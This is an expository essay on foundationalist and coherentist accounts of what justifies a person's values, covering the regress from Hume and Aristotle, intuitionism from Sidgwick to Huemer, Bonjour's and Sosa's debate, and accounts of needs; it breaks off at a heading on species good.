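# Foundationalism and coherentism about values, and whether fixed commitments can support revisable ones

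## Why justifying a value leads to a regress

Foundationalism and coherentism about values are rival accounts of what supports a person's values, the things they consider worth pursuing, protecting or respecting. People mostly defend one value by citing another, and someone can then ask what supports that one. Foundationalists hold that some values need no support from others and that all the rest depend on these. Coherentists hold that values support one another as members of a system. Both views have older counterparts in the theory of knowledge, where philosophers ask what supports beliefs, and much of the argument about values borrows from there.

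In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume illustrated the problem with an imagined conversation. A man says that he exercises to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. He might also say that he wants health because he needs it for his work, that he works for money, and that he wants money because it is the instrument of pleasure. Hume thought it absurd to ask for a reason beyond that. The same end can therefore be justified by more than one chain of reasons, and those chains can end in different places.

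Hume used the example as part of a larger argument that reason alone is not the source of morals. On his account, we use reason to discover what is true or false and which means lead to which ends, but the ends themselves come from sentiment. He argues that there cannot be a "progress in infinitum", so something must be desirable on its own account, because it agrees directly with human feeling. The conversation shows that the man's answers run out at pain, but it is less clear that it shows pain is a proper place to stop. A person may stop giving reasons because none is needed or because he has none, and an observer can't tell which.

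### Kinds of ends, and Aristotle's argument

An end is a goal that an agent pursues. In *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher David Schmidtz distinguishes kinds of ends by imagining that he wakes up wanting to run two miles. If he wants to run for its own sake, the run is a final end. If he wants to run in order to be healthy, it is an instrumental end. If he wants to run because he wants some aerobic exercise, it is a constitutive end, because the run is his exercise that morning rather than a means to it. A stationary bicycle would also provide aerobic exercise, and he could choose between the two by asking which is easier on his knees or whether the noise would bother the neighbours.

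These kinds overlap. A man can love running and also run for his health, so someone asking why he runs may stop at the running or go on to ask why he wants to be healthy. Hume's "ultimate end" is therefore a stricter notion than a final end, because an ultimate end serves no further end. Schmidtz also uses "end" to describe what people pursue, not what they ought to pursue. We can know that someone has an end without knowing whether it is worth having or how he came to have it. For example, people sometimes choose a final end in order to have something to pursue.

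The classic argument that chains of ends must stop is much older than Hume. Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people make bridles for riding and ride for war, and that we pursue the lower end for the sake of the higher. In the second chapter of Book I, he wrote that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain". He seems to mean that an instrumental end is worth pursuing only because of the end it serves, so if no end were worth pursuing for itself, none would be worth pursuing at all.

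Aristotle goes on to speak of a single chief good, and commentators have often accused him of a logical error. Elizabeth Anscombe's version of the charge, which *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* (2026) tries to answer, is that he moves from "all chains must stop somewhere" to "there is somewhere where all chains must stop". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as every road may end in some town without all of them ending in the same town. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, offers a reading that avoids the error. If there is an end for whose sake we pursue everything else, then every other end serves something beyond itself, so only this one could serve nothing further. On that reading, Aristotle assumes, at least for the sake of argument, that such an end exists, and infers only that it is unique and serves nothing further. This matters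 little for the regress, because two stopping places, such as Hume's pain and pleasure, would halt it as well as one.

A subtler but more important gap is that ruling out endless chains does not rule out loops, as Vranas points out. A man may work in order to earn, earn in order to eat, and eat in order to be fit for work. He has only three ends, but none of them is the last. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe defend Aristotle by saying that such a man could get everything he desires and still get nothing he really wants, since he wants none of it for its own sake. Vranas replies that members of a loop can also be wanted for themselves. If the man enjoys his dinners, his ends still form a loop, but he now gets something he wants for its own sake. This seems right, and it suggests that Aristotle was troubled by a life without final ends, which a life whose ends support each other in a circle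 can still have.

The status of the "empty and vain" claim is also unclear. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, finds that the conditional seems false as it stands but is plausible as a remark about ordinary human lives and psychology. The 2026 chapter reads it as advice that rational agents do better to organise their lives around a final end. On this reading, an agent who does not do so reasons badly about what to do but does not attempt the impossible. Neither reading proves that chains of ends have to stop.

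Logic does not supply a stopping point either. Peijnenburg (2010), in *Epistemic Foundationalism and Aristotle's Principle of the Absolute*, discusses the Dutch logician Evert Willem Beth, who found the same pattern behind arguments for a first cause, an unmoved mover and a supreme good. Each assumes that if some things stand in a certain relation, there must be one thing to which all the others stand in that relation and which stands in it to none of them. Beth showed by counterexample that this inference is invalid. Among the positive whole numbers, 1 is larger than none of the others, but there is no such number once zero and the negative numbers are included. Whether a series has to stop therefore depends on both the relation and the items, so both have to be examined in the case of values.

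### Three claims that cannot all be true

The philosopher Andrew Cling has put the regress for beliefs as a small set of claims, each plausible and jointly inconsistent, which Roche, in *A reply to Cling's "The epistemic regress problem"*, sets out in detail. Carried over to values, they come to this:

1. A value can support another only if some value supports it in turn.
2. If support always required an endless series of supports, nothing would support anything.
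3. At least one value supports another.

Suppose health supports exercise, as the third claim says. By the first claim, something supports health, something supports that, and so on, so any support requires an endless series. By the second claim, there is then no support, which contradicts the third. An endless series can be circular or infinite. A circular series has infinitely many places but only finitely many members, which repeat, as when a man works to earn, earns to eat, and eats to work. An infinite series has new members without limit.

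Anyone who accepts the reasoning has to give up one of the claims. Foundationalists give up the first, holding that some values support others without receiving support from other values, so the chain stops there. Coherentists give up the second as it applies to circles, and most would also reject the picture of a chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that, on their view, a belief is justified by belonging to a coherent system rather than by having justification passed to it from another belief. The forum essay *Circular Reasoning* notes that a circular argument is logically valid, and that its obvious failing is that it cannot persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion. Whether it can justify the conclusion for someone who already accepts it is a separate question.

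Infinitists give up the second claim as it applies to series that never repeat. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, they allow neither circular nor foundational reasons, which leaves a potentially unlimited chain. The usual objection is that finite minds cannot complete an infinite chain of reasoning. Peijnenburg has a reply for the case in which each proposition only makes the next more probable. In a colony of bacteria, for example, a daughter might carry a certain mutation with probability 0.99 if her mother carries it and 0.02 if her mother does not. If the ancestry goes back forever, the probability p that a bacterium today carries the mutation must satisfy p = 0.99p + 0.02(1 − p), so p is exactly two thirds. If instead we know that an ancestor 150 generations back carried the mutation, the probability is 0.670. The endless chain therefore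 gives a definite value, and the starting point makes almost no difference.

So the second claim is not obviously true. A foundationalist can still ask where the figures 0.99 and 0.02 come from, since the chain does not supply them. There is also a difficulty specific to values. A person can form as many beliefs about arithmetic as she likes (2 is greater than 1, 3 is greater than 1, and so on), but it is hard to think of an endless series of different things that someone values, each for the sake of the next. The endless chain looks like the least promising of the four responses for values.

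The remaining response is scepticism, which gives up the third claim. The regress argument does not refute scepticism because, as the encyclopedia's article on foundationalism notes, it shows at most that if justification is possible, it has a foundationalist structure. That justification is possible is a further premise. Almost everyone grants this premise for beliefs in general, because a sceptic who denies it cannot be justified in believing scepticism. A sceptic about values alone does not have this problem. Her belief that no value has any justification is not itself a value, so she may have excellent reasons for it. Scepticism is therefore easier to defend in ethics than in the theory of knowledge, and foundationalists and coherentists about values both need to answer it more fully.

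Schmidtz rejects a halfway position found in much of social science, which treats rational choice as the choice of means to given ends and says nothing about the ends. On this view, chains of reasons stop, as foundationalists say they do, but at ends that have no justification.

That position is easier to hold about desires than about judgments, and the regress can arise for either. Hume's questions are about what a man wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) applies the regress to what is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, perhaps because that brings them pleasure, and if someone asks what is good about pleasure, the natural reply is "It just is." Someone who says this has made a claim that, on the face of it, is true or false. A desire to avoid pain can be strong or weak, or conflict with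 other desires, but merely as a desire it is not true or false. The bacterial arithmetic could at best apply to judgments, since only something that can be true has a probability of being true.

The two regresses also need not stop at the same point in one person. A smoker may want a cigarette for its own sake while judging that there is nothing good about it. Her chain of wants ends with the cigarette, but her judgment does not support wanting it.

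Some philosophers deny that value judgments are true or false. Emotivists, for example, take "pleasure is good" to be closer to a cheer than to a statement. The regress remains even on their view, because they still have to separate what people favour for itself from what they favour for its results. John Dewey and Monroe Beardsley posed a more direct challenge. Dewey held that what is an end in one context is a means in another, and Beardsley argued that all value is derivative. Beardsley denied the step that seems natural in the example about helping, from "this is good because of that" to "something is good in its own right", partly because he thought nobody could know whether a thing had value of that kind. But even if that is so, as the encyclopedia's article replies, it does not follow that nothing has it.

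### What "fixed" can mean

In Hume's example, a man's hatred of pain is a persuasive place to end the regress partly because it is fixed in three ways. He could not easily stop hating pain, he cites no further value to justify hating it, and he judges other things, such as exercise and medicine, by how much pain they spare him. "Fixed" can mean any of these, so an argument that starts with one meaning and ends with another is flawed.

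Something is causally fixed if it is hard or impossible for the agent to change, as an addiction is. An addict may wish his craving gone and find that it stays. Yet he might not justify any of his other values by appeal to the drug, or judge any of his other ends by whether they fit with it.

A value has justificatory priority if it supports other values without needing support from them. It does not have to be firmly held. Suppose a woman hears a song and judges that it is worth hearing for its own sake. If foundationalists are right, that judgment can support her plan to buy a concert ticket without help from anything else she values. Yet a second hearing may be enough to change her mind, and she would not assess her career or her friendships by the song. A judgment that needs no support from others can therefore still be overturned. Descartes wanted foundations for knowledge that were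 beyond doubt, but hardly any beliefs are infallible, beyond such things as "I exist", and so few could not support much.

People can also judge other ends by an end that is neither basic nor hard to give up. A runner who has entered a marathon judges invitations, meals and bedtimes by whether they suit her training. She entered for her health, so the marathon is not a basic end, and she would give it up if she sprained her ankle. Schmidtz makes the same point about whole lives, arguing that people need a fairly stable frame of things they already care about before they can assess a new end. The frame need not be permanent, and they may outgrow parts of it as they outgrow childhood.

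The different senses are easiest to confuse in the case of survival. Most people have the end of staying alive without having chosen it, and biology explains why. Schmidtz still calls this a loose end, because explaining why people have an end does not yet give them a reason to keep it. Biology also does not settle whether being unable to give up an end could itself be such a reason.

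## The view that some values need no support from others

Foundationalists have to explain why it is legitimate to stop giving reasons at some points and arbitrary at others, since someone who answers every question with "I just like it" has also stopped. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* lists two common answers. One is that a person can recognise by reason that certain moral claims are true, simply by understanding them. The other is that people learn what is good through experience, such as by taking a cool swim.

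Foundationalism leaves open which values are basic and allows them to be uncertain. Stopping the regress requires only that some values get their support from something other than further values. Robert Audi, who has defended foundationalism about values since the early 1980s, holds that basic values can be mistaken and that other considerations can overturn them. Foundationalism that allows this is called modest foundationalism, and nearly all current foundationalists accept it.

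### Judgments that need no proof

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for moral principles that a person could accept without deriving them from anything else. He wanted to avoid doctrines that only bring us back to common opinion or lead us in a circle. For example, "Give people what they deserve" is hard to deny, but it is of little use to anyone who does not already know what people deserve.

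Sidgwick named four conditions that would together give an apparently self-evident principle the highest certainty we can attain, and thought that the premises of any trustworthy inquiry must come close to meeting them. Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, lists them:

1. The terms of the principle are clear and precise.
2. Careful reflection confirms that it is self-evident.
3. It is consistent with the other principles that one takes to be self-evident.
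4. Other people, or at least the experts, do not generally deny it.

The rule "always keep your promises" does badly on these tests. It is unclear whether it covers a promise made under threat. It also conflicts with "always help people in danger" whenever keeping an appointment means walking past an accident. Sidgwick thought two more abstract principles did better: that the good of any one person matters as much as the good of any other, and that a rational person must aim at the good in general rather than at some part of it. He combined these with some claims about what is good to argue for utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much happiness as possible.

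The last two tests compare a principle with other principles and with other people's opinions, so they may look coherentist. *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* (Skelton 2010) describes a dispute between John Rawls, who thought Sidgwick justified utilitarianism by how well it fits with common-sense morality, and Peter Singer, who reads Sidgwick as a foundationalist. The tests are compatible with Singer's reading, because conflict can reduce a principle's support even if that support did not come from agreement. Similarly, a witness has some credibility because she was present at the event, and she loses credibility if she contradicts other witnesses.

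In the early twentieth century, W. D. Ross kept the idea of self-evidence but rejected utilitarianism. Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move apartments, then finds that she could do slightly more good elsewhere. If acts are right only because they do the most good, she should break the promise. Ross replied that ordinary people think she should help because she promised to.

W. D. Ross proposed seven basic duties: keeping faith, making amends, gratitude, justice, doing good, improving oneself and not harming others. He called them "prima facie" duties, meaning that each counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed by a weightier duty. The principles "a promise is a reason to act" and "someone's danger is a reason to act" are therefore consistent, even when an accident makes it impossible to act on both.

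Ross compared these duties to mathematical axioms, which need no proof. But he did not think people could derive the right decision from them the way they derive theorems from axioms. When duties conflict, the right decision is not self-evident and does not follow from the list, so a person has to use judgment. Foundations of this kind support the rest of someone's moral views without fully determining them. Ross also thought people first see the force of a duty in particular cases and only later grasp the general principle. People can therefore discover a basic principle through examples even though its credibility does not depend on them.

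A self-evident claim need not be obvious. Audi defines it as a truth that a person has justification for believing, and can know, on the basis of an adequate understanding of it. One of his examples is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, which sounds false until one thinks of a woman carrying her daughter's embryo. Another is that if p entails q, q entails r, r entails s, and s is false, then p is false. Many people have to work through this slowly, but once they understand it they don't need a further premise.

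Stratton-Lake, in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, notes that Audi's account of self-evidence improves on earlier ones. For Audi, adequately understanding a self-evident claim justifies believing it but does not compel belief, so someone can understand the claim and still not believe it. The claim may also have a proof, though nobody needs the proof to be justified in believing it.

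On this definition, a self-evident claim cannot be false, but people can be wrong about which claims are self-evident. They can also lose their justification for a claim that is self-evident, as a mathematician might lose confidence in a sound proof after several good colleagues report an error in it.

The oldest objection is that thoughtful people disagree about moral principles. If understanding a principle were enough to know it, moral philosophers should have converged by now. But some disagreements concern facts rather than values. People who disagree about boiling lobsters alive may agree that pain is bad and differ only on whether lobsters feel it. Other disagreements concern how much weight to give considerations that both sides accept, and Ross never took these weights to be self-evident. Such differences account for much of the disagreement about Ross's duties but much less of the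 disagreement about Sidgwick's principles, since Ross understood the claim that we must always aim at the general good and still rejected it.

Experiments raise a similar doubt. Bedke describes a 1996 experiment in which Petrinovich and O'Neill asked people about diverting a runaway trolley so that it would kill one person rather than five. On average, people slightly disagreed with throwing the switch when the wording mentioned the one who would die, and slightly agreed when it mentioned the five who would be saved. These were overall verdicts on a hard case, and the average answers were close to neutral under both wordings. The effect is therefore a good reason to distrust fine judgments about trolleys, but a much weaker reason to doubt that saving a life counts in favour of an act.

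### When something merely seems true

Most recent intuitionists have moved away from self-evidence, partly because it is hard to say which truths have it and why. Many of them start instead from how things seem. According to Michael Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism, a person who believes something because it seems true to her has some justification for believing it. Other considerations can defeat this justification. On this view, the way things seem gives a judgment initial credibility, before anyone has considered how well it fits with other judgments.

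A seeming differs from a belief because something can seem true to a person who doesn't believe it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, a utilitarian who has argued himself into thinking that a surgeon should take one healthy person's organs to save five may still find that it seems wrong. This difference helps with the regress of justification. It makes sense to ask what justifies a belief but not what justifies the look of a line, so the look can support a belief without needing support itself.

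The principle implies that a person deceived by a demon about everything would still be justified in believing that things are as they seem. Some philosophers reject it for that reason, and hold that a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable process. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objects more harshly that claims to have a faculty for justifying basic moral beliefs are a form of dogmatism, in which people insist on the beliefs they cherish to avoid having to defend them.

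Huemer gives some seemings more weight than others. He thinks culture, self-interest, strong emotion and evolution distort many moral intuitions, and that abstract intuitions tend to overgeneralise. He puts more trust in formal ones, such as that if tea is better than coffee and coffee is better than water, then tea must be better than water. This makes the view less dogmatic, but it leaves fewer intuitions to build on, and it is hard to see how purely formal principles could support any conclusion about what is worth pursuing.

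Sinnott-Armstrong also has a more precise argument. He says that anyone who knows about these distortions has to check an intuition before relying on it, and that her justification then rests on the check and so on other beliefs. Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow reply that a check can remove a doubt without becoming the source of support. This seems right, since someone who checks that a shop's lighting is normal before judging the colour of a coat still judges the colour by looking. But the foundationalist has to concede that the person now needs other beliefs in order to keep her basic one, even if they don't support it.

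### From an experience to an action

In *The Architecture of Reason* (2001), Audi argues that rational desires have the same foundational structure as judgments. As Ishtiyaque Haji explains in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Audi starts from the idea that seeing something can support a belief without being a belief. An experience can likewise support a desire without being a desire.

Audi's example is swimming. A woman who has swum in a lake may want to do so again for its own sake, because of the refreshing feel of the water and the sense of moving through it. On Audi's account, her desire rests directly on these qualities, and she need not also have a separate desire for refreshing feelings that the swim would serve. If she did, we could ask what supported that desire, and the regress would continue.

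She also believes that cycling down the valley road after work will take her to the lake. Together with her desire to swim, this belief gives her a new, instrumental desire to cycle. If she has good reason for the belief, her desire to cycle and her action of getting on the bicycle both inherit some of the rationality of her desire to swim. Both would inherit very little if she had picked the road at random.

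Each step can fail separately. If the lake has become warm and full of weeds since her last visit, the swim no longer has the qualities she wants it for. Her desire to swim is then objectively ill-grounded, though still reasonable from her point of view. A road closure sign would undermine her desire to cycle but not her desire to swim. If a doctor warned her that swimming would worsen an ear infection, it could be irrational to go, but what is good about swimming would not change.

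Audi's basic desires can be assessed, because experience can support them well or badly. This differs from the position that Schmidtz found in much of social science, where chains of reasons stop at ends that nobody can assess. Hume's man could give no reason for hating pain, but Audi would say that what pain feels like supports his hatred, even though he has no further value to cite.

Audi also applies this account to desires about other people's experiences. If the woman wants a swim for its qualities, those qualities don't depend on the swim being hers. She knows that other people enjoy similar experiences for similar reasons, so Audi argues that it is rational for her to want such experiences for them, and for their sake. He adds that someone who wholly lacked this desire would be open to rational criticism, though not irrational.

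Haji doubts this last step. A person can know that others resemble him and still not care about them, and he can care about someone who is unlike him. Caring seems to involve an attachment to the particular person, and recognising a similarity doesn't create that attachment. Audi's argument explains why it makes sense to want other people to enjoy themselves, but it is weaker as an argument that people must want this, because it leaves unclear what mistake an indifferent person has made.

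Haji also imagines a woman whom surgeons have given new values that she cannot shed. Audi thinks that the victim of a demon's hallucinations can act quite rationally, because her actions fit her experience. He also thinks that rationality requires autonomy, which the surgeons' victim seems to lack. Haji asks why the two cases should differ, since both women respond equally well to their experience. If they do differ, then good support from experience is not enough to make a desire rational, and the desire must also be the person's own in some sense Audi would have to explain.

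In his review of *The Architecture of Reason*, Morton (2002) questions whether pleasant experience can support all the desires a person needs. People want many things that do them good but give them little pleasure. He describes a scientist who studies the genetics of malaria-carrying mosquitoes and also acts on her everyday wish to cooperate with others in small matters, never asking whether cooperating is pleasant or good for her. Morton thinks she is perfectly reasonable as long as her life goes well and she achieves her main aims.

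Audi can partly answer Morton's criticism, because his basic desires include not only pleasure and the avoidance of pain but also the pursuit of goals whose achievement realises some human capacity. The scientist's research could count as such a goal. Her habit of cooperating is harder to fit in, since it seems to be reasonable because of how things turn out rather than because of anything she has experienced and could reflect on. The criticism is a stronger objection to Audi's choice of foundations than to foundationalism itself, since a foundationalist could accept it and choose different foundations.

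### The dilemma about the base

A more general objection is that nothing could support other values without needing support itself. Bonjour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, gives a clear version of this objection for beliefs, and suspects that Wilfrid Sellars had something similar in mind in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind".

Bonjour begins with the point of justification, which he takes to be getting at the truth. If a basic belief is better than a guess, it must have some feature that makes it likely to be true. Call the feature F. There is then an argument available:

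1. This belief has feature F.
2. Beliefs with feature F are very likely to be true.
3. So this belief is very likely to be true.

Bonjour thinks that the believer must herself have reason to accept both premises, since otherwise the truth of her belief is an accident from her point of view. If the belief is about the world, she cannot know both premises by pure reflection. At least one of them needs support from experience, so her supposedly basic belief depends on another belief. The argument does not assume that basic beliefs must be certain, so it also applies to modest foundationalism.

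The natural reply is that her support comes from direct awareness rather than from another belief. She sees the book, so she has reason to believe that it is red. Bonjour answers with a dilemma. If the awareness has content, so that it represents the book as being red, it can support the belief, but it could also be wrong and needs a reason of its own. If it has no content, it needs no reason, but it gives her no reason to believe one thing rather than another. He thinks the content that enables a state to give support also makes it need support. Inventing a halfway state that gives support without needing any would be like ending a series of causes with an event that can cause things but needs no cause.

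The dilemma also applies to the swimmer. If her experience presents the swim as good, we can ask whether it is right. If it is only a feeling of coolness on her skin, it is hard to see why it supports wanting to swim rather than wanting to get out. Huemer's seemings face the same question, since they have content. Koons, in *A Fatal Dilemma for Direct Realist Foundationalism*, argues against Huemer and others that no observation, whether of a simple colour or a complex object, can justify a person's belief unless she has further knowledge or justified beliefs.

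Bonjour limits his argument to empirical knowledge, and says that foundationalism may be unavoidable for what people know by reflection alone. Sidgwick and Ross thought that we know basic moral principles in that way. If they were right, this form of the dilemma does not apply to them, but they still need to explain how understanding a principle could be enough to justify it. The meanings of the words seem to explain this for "a vixen is a female", but the meaning of "promise" does not so obviously explain why promises give us reasons, and people who deny that they do don't seem to be making a mistake about words. Bedke leaves the question open, and it is probably the weakest point in the case for self-evident duties.

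Sosa replies to the dilemma in *The Raft and the Pyramid*. He compares foundationalism to a pyramid resting on its base, and coherentism to a raft that its crew can repair only while it is afloat. He first argues, using examples from ethics, that something without content can justify something else. A community's practice can be justified by the reduction in suffering it brings, even though that reduction is not a belief and represents nothing.

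He also denies that a foundation must guarantee against error. A belief can be justified without being true, just as an action can be justified without being the best one. A doctor who safely delivered the infant Hitler acted well on any reasonable view, although the results might have been better if the doctor had acted worse.

Sosa's most important argument is that coherentists cannot meet the demand either. According to the objection, a basic belief with feature F is justified only if the person has reason to believe that it has F and that beliefs with F are mostly true. Coherentists think that a belief is justified because it belongs to a coherent system, so by the same reasoning the person would need reason to believe that her belief belongs to such a system and that beliefs in such systems are mostly true. These further beliefs would also have to cohere, and she would need reason to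 believe that they do, and so on without end. Anyone who uses the demand against foundationalism must drop it to defend coherentism, and Sosa sees no relevant difference between the two cases.

This rests on a point about values in general. If a car is good, an exact copy of it is equally good, because its goodness depends on features such as economy and reliability. Sosa thinks justification works the same way, so a complete theory has to explain how it depends on things that are not themselves matters of justification. He illustrates this with a deliberately crude theory of goodness, in which every pleasure is good, whatever causes something good is good, and nothing else is good. The theory is false, but it has the right form because it explains everything good in terms of pleasure and causation. Coherentism has this form too, if its supporters can define coherence without using words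 such as "justified". If only justified things could justify anything, foundationalism and coherentism would both fail.

Sosa also offers a counterexample to coherentism. Someone has a splitting headache and believes that she has one. If we could replace that belief, and the few others connected with it, with their opposites while leaving the headache as it was, her beliefs would fit together as well as before, but her new belief that she feels fine would be unjustified. The headache, which is not a belief, must make the difference. Pain also provides the most plausible example of a value that needs no support from others. If a headache can support the belief that it hurts without help from other beliefs, it may also support wanting it to stop without help from other values. It does not follow that it can, because the belief is true when she has the headache, and a desire is not true or false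 in that way. But the claim that only values can support values now needs an argument.

Sosa thinks that foundationalists still have to say whether "visual experience supports beliefs about colour" is a fundamental principle. If it is, they will need other principles for hearing and touch, and more for creatures with senses we cannot imagine, with nothing to unify them. If it is not, they need to state the deeper principle from which it follows. Foundationalists about values face the same choice. Either the feel of cool water, the relief of rest and the pleasure of understanding a proof each support desires by a separate basic principle, or there is a more general truth about which experiences are worth having, and that truth is the real foundation. Ross accepted a list of seven duties with no deeper principle to support them. Sosa's objection about disunity would count against him, although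 the correct theory need not be unified.

The dilemma defeats foundationalists who think that a bare sensation gives a person a reason she could state in an argument. It also defeats those who grant that justification always requires a reason to trust what one relies on, but exempt their favourite beliefs or desires without explanation. It does not defeat modest foundationalists who reject that requirement for everyone, since coherentism could not meet it either. However, they must accept that a person can be entitled to rely on something without being able to show that it is reliable, which Bonjour found intolerable.

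### Whether a foundation needs work of its own

A recent exchange on an internet forum concerned a similar point. In his 2024 essay *Circular Reasoning*, Abram Demski writes that any foundation is also open to the same kind of justification that everything else needs. He is willing to collect excellent foundational theories, such as classical logic, that justify a great many beliefs. But he does not expect to find axioms that everyone finds obvious as soon as they are stated, and he thinks that making them seem obvious always takes work. He concludes that justification must either go in circles or continue forever.

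One reader objected that this dismisses foundationalism far too quickly. Foundationalists look for beliefs that seem to need no justification and can justify others, rather than choosing basic beliefs arbitrarily. A claim can also need no further justification once someone fully understands it, even if it wasn't obvious beforehand. Demski, replying to a different reader in the comments on *Circular Reasoning*, granted that the essay contains no significant argument that circular justification is necessary in practice. He called the claim an observation about how things seem to him, and said the remark about foundations was the closest thing to an argument for it.

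Howard Nye (2015), in a chapter of *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods*, calls a principle directly plausible if it seems true when considered apart from what it entails and what entails it. He thinks direct plausibility is the foundation of ethics but fallible, because principles often seem plausible only to people who have not grasped what they mean. Much ethical reasoning therefore consists of clarifying principles and looking for better ones.

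Nye considers the principle that it is wrong to kill innocent human beings, and asks what we would think about killing intelligent extraterrestrials who were psychologically just like us. Most people think this would be wrong too, so being human may not be what matters most. Perhaps killing is wrong largely because it deprives the victim of a future. The example helps us find a more general principle, but Nye thinks that principle must then be plausible in its own right. He even says that a conflict with our reactions to particular cases is never in itself a reason to reject a principle. Modest foundationalists need not agree. If a principle can start with some credibility because it seems true, it is not clear why a judgment about a case could not.

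Nye's most useful example is a slaveholder to whom race seems to matter in itself. Looking at more cases might never correct him, because he would judge them all the same way. Nye would instead point out that race amounts to superficial traits, such as skin colour and hair texture, that result from where someone's ancestors lived. With that clearly in mind, the slaveholder may find it implausible that race could matter in itself. He would probably look for other excuses, such as a difference in intelligence. Nye answers that excuse with Thomas Jefferson's remark that Newton's superior understanding did not make him the lord of other people.

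Demski could fairly say that this is work, and that part of it is giving the slaveholder a fact he had overlooked. But it differs from deriving a conclusion, because the fact about skin colour does not entail that skin colour is morally irrelevant. The fact helps him see what he is judging, but he still has to judge it. Demski has a good argument against foundations that are supposed to be obvious to everyone or exempt from examination, but it does not show that a principle that has survived examination gets its support from other principles.

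But Nye also compares whole sets of principles, and accepts the set that remains most plausible after clarification. He may therefore reject a principle that is plausible by itself if it conflicts with others that are more plausible.

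## The view that needs and unavoidable cares supply the base

The foundationalists discussed so far rest a person's values on judgments that seem true to her or on experiences she finds good. Other philosophers start from something she has before she reflects, such as needs she did not choose or cares she cannot give up. These look like natural places for a chain of reasons to stop, since she cannot get rid of them just by deciding to. But needs and cares differ, since a person can need something she doesn't care about.

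### Needs and harm

People often say "need" when they mean only that something would serve a goal. An arsonist needs a match, but his need matters no more than his goal does. The political philosopher Brian Barry thought all needs are like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he took "she needs X" to be short for "she needs X in order to do Y", and held that the only interesting questions are about Y.

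David Wiggins disagreed with Barry in his 1985 essay "Claims of Need". In one of his examples, which McLeod discusses in *Absolute Biological Needs* (2014), a man says he needs £200 to buy a suit. We might reply that he doesn't need £200, because he doesn't need the suit. If Barry were right, the man could refute us just by saying what he wants the suit for. Wiggins thought that answer would deliberately misunderstand our reply. The man has to show that he can't get on without the suit, or that his life will be blighted without it. Wiggins concluded that "need" also has an absolute sense, in which the purpose is already settled. In this sense, a person needs what she must have to avoid harm.

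In *To Have a Need*, Colton (2023) defines needs in terms of realistic futures. These are the ways the world could go from now on, given its past and its laws of nature, that are realistic for the technology, economy and politics of the time. A person needs something if she has it in every realistic future in which she is unharmed, and there is at least one such future. A woman with diabetes may need insulin next month because there is no realistic future in which she stays well without it. If doctors found a cure this week, she would no longer need next month's supply. Social norms also limit which futures count. For example, people need money for shoes partly because stealing them is unacceptable.

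Some needs are more fixed than others. Wiggins called a need entrenched if it is hard to modify, and basic if it comes from a law of nature or from an unalterable feature of the environment or the human constitution. A commuter may need a car, but a new bus route would end that need. No similar change would end her need for water. The best candidates for a base are the needs Wiggins called "vital", meaning that they are entrenched, have hardly any substitutes and cause serious harm if they go unmet.

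Unlike wants, needs also don't depend on what a person believes. A sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C. Vitamin C is ascorbic acid, so he needs ascorbic acid, even if he has never heard of it. But he could want vitamin C without wanting ascorbic acid if he didn't know they were the same thing. Wanting is an attitude towards a thing as the person conceives of it, and Wiggins argued that needing is not.

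McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, accepts this argument and adds that needs are not feelings either. A man with a stomach injury may feel thirsty when he needs to avoid drinking, and trees need water though they feel nothing. McLeod thinks people learn what they need mostly from others or by inference, as a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. People can't decide to stop needing shelter, even if they decide to go without it. Vital needs are therefore causally fixed, though only experiments can show how far they determine what people come to want.

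Colton argues that Wiggins's analysis gets several cases wrong. Suppose someone wakes up in the desert at sunset, wearing shorts and a T-shirt. She seems to need a fire, and she seems to need warm clothes. But either would save her, so neither is present in every future in which she is unharmed. The analysis therefore implies that she needs only something that will keep her warm or take her to safety. It also implies that someone with a painful dental appointment tomorrow needs to skip it, since she can't otherwise be unharmed tomorrow. And people seem to need vaccinations, even though many would stay healthy without them. Colton proposes comparing what would happen with and without the thing. Roughly, a person needs it if her life would otherwise go worse, relative to a certain minimum standard. He then extends this to cover risks.

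These objections change the list of needs, but the base would still be the avoidance of harm. A bigger problem is that "harm" is itself a value term. Wiggins relied on standards of harm and flourishing that vary with context. David Miller follows him in tying needs to harm, and counts people as harmed if they can't live a minimally decent life in their own society, so literacy is a need in some societies but not in others. We can't apply either account without already knowing something about what makes a life go badly.

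McLeod tries to find needs that don't depend on values. Every organism needs certain things to survive, and would need them even if nothing had ever been conscious. He leaves open whether values could depend on these needs. But the fact that a plant will die without water doesn't show that there is any reason to water it. If a foundationalist defines needs as what organisms require to survive, needs are matters of fact, but the foundationalist still has to explain why survival matters. If needs are instead what people require to avoid harm, they do seem to matter, but only because avoiding harm already matters.

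In the second case Barry seems to be partly right, because the need for water then rests on something further. Wiggins would reply that avoiding harm is part of the meaning of "need", not a further end. Shaw (2023), in *The Necessity of ‘Need’*, says that few philosophers still accept this claim about meaning. Most now think the word has one meaning and context supplies the standard, as when a barista needs to grind the coffee finer. Shaw defends part of Wiggins's view by pointing out that an evil king can say "Tom needs to be executed" but not "Tom has a need to be executed", because the second sentence is about Tom's own welfare. A foundationalist doesn't have to take a side, because avoiding harm is a plausible place for reasons to stop whatever "need" means. But the foundation is then the badness of harm rather than the fact of need.

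### What is good for a member of a species

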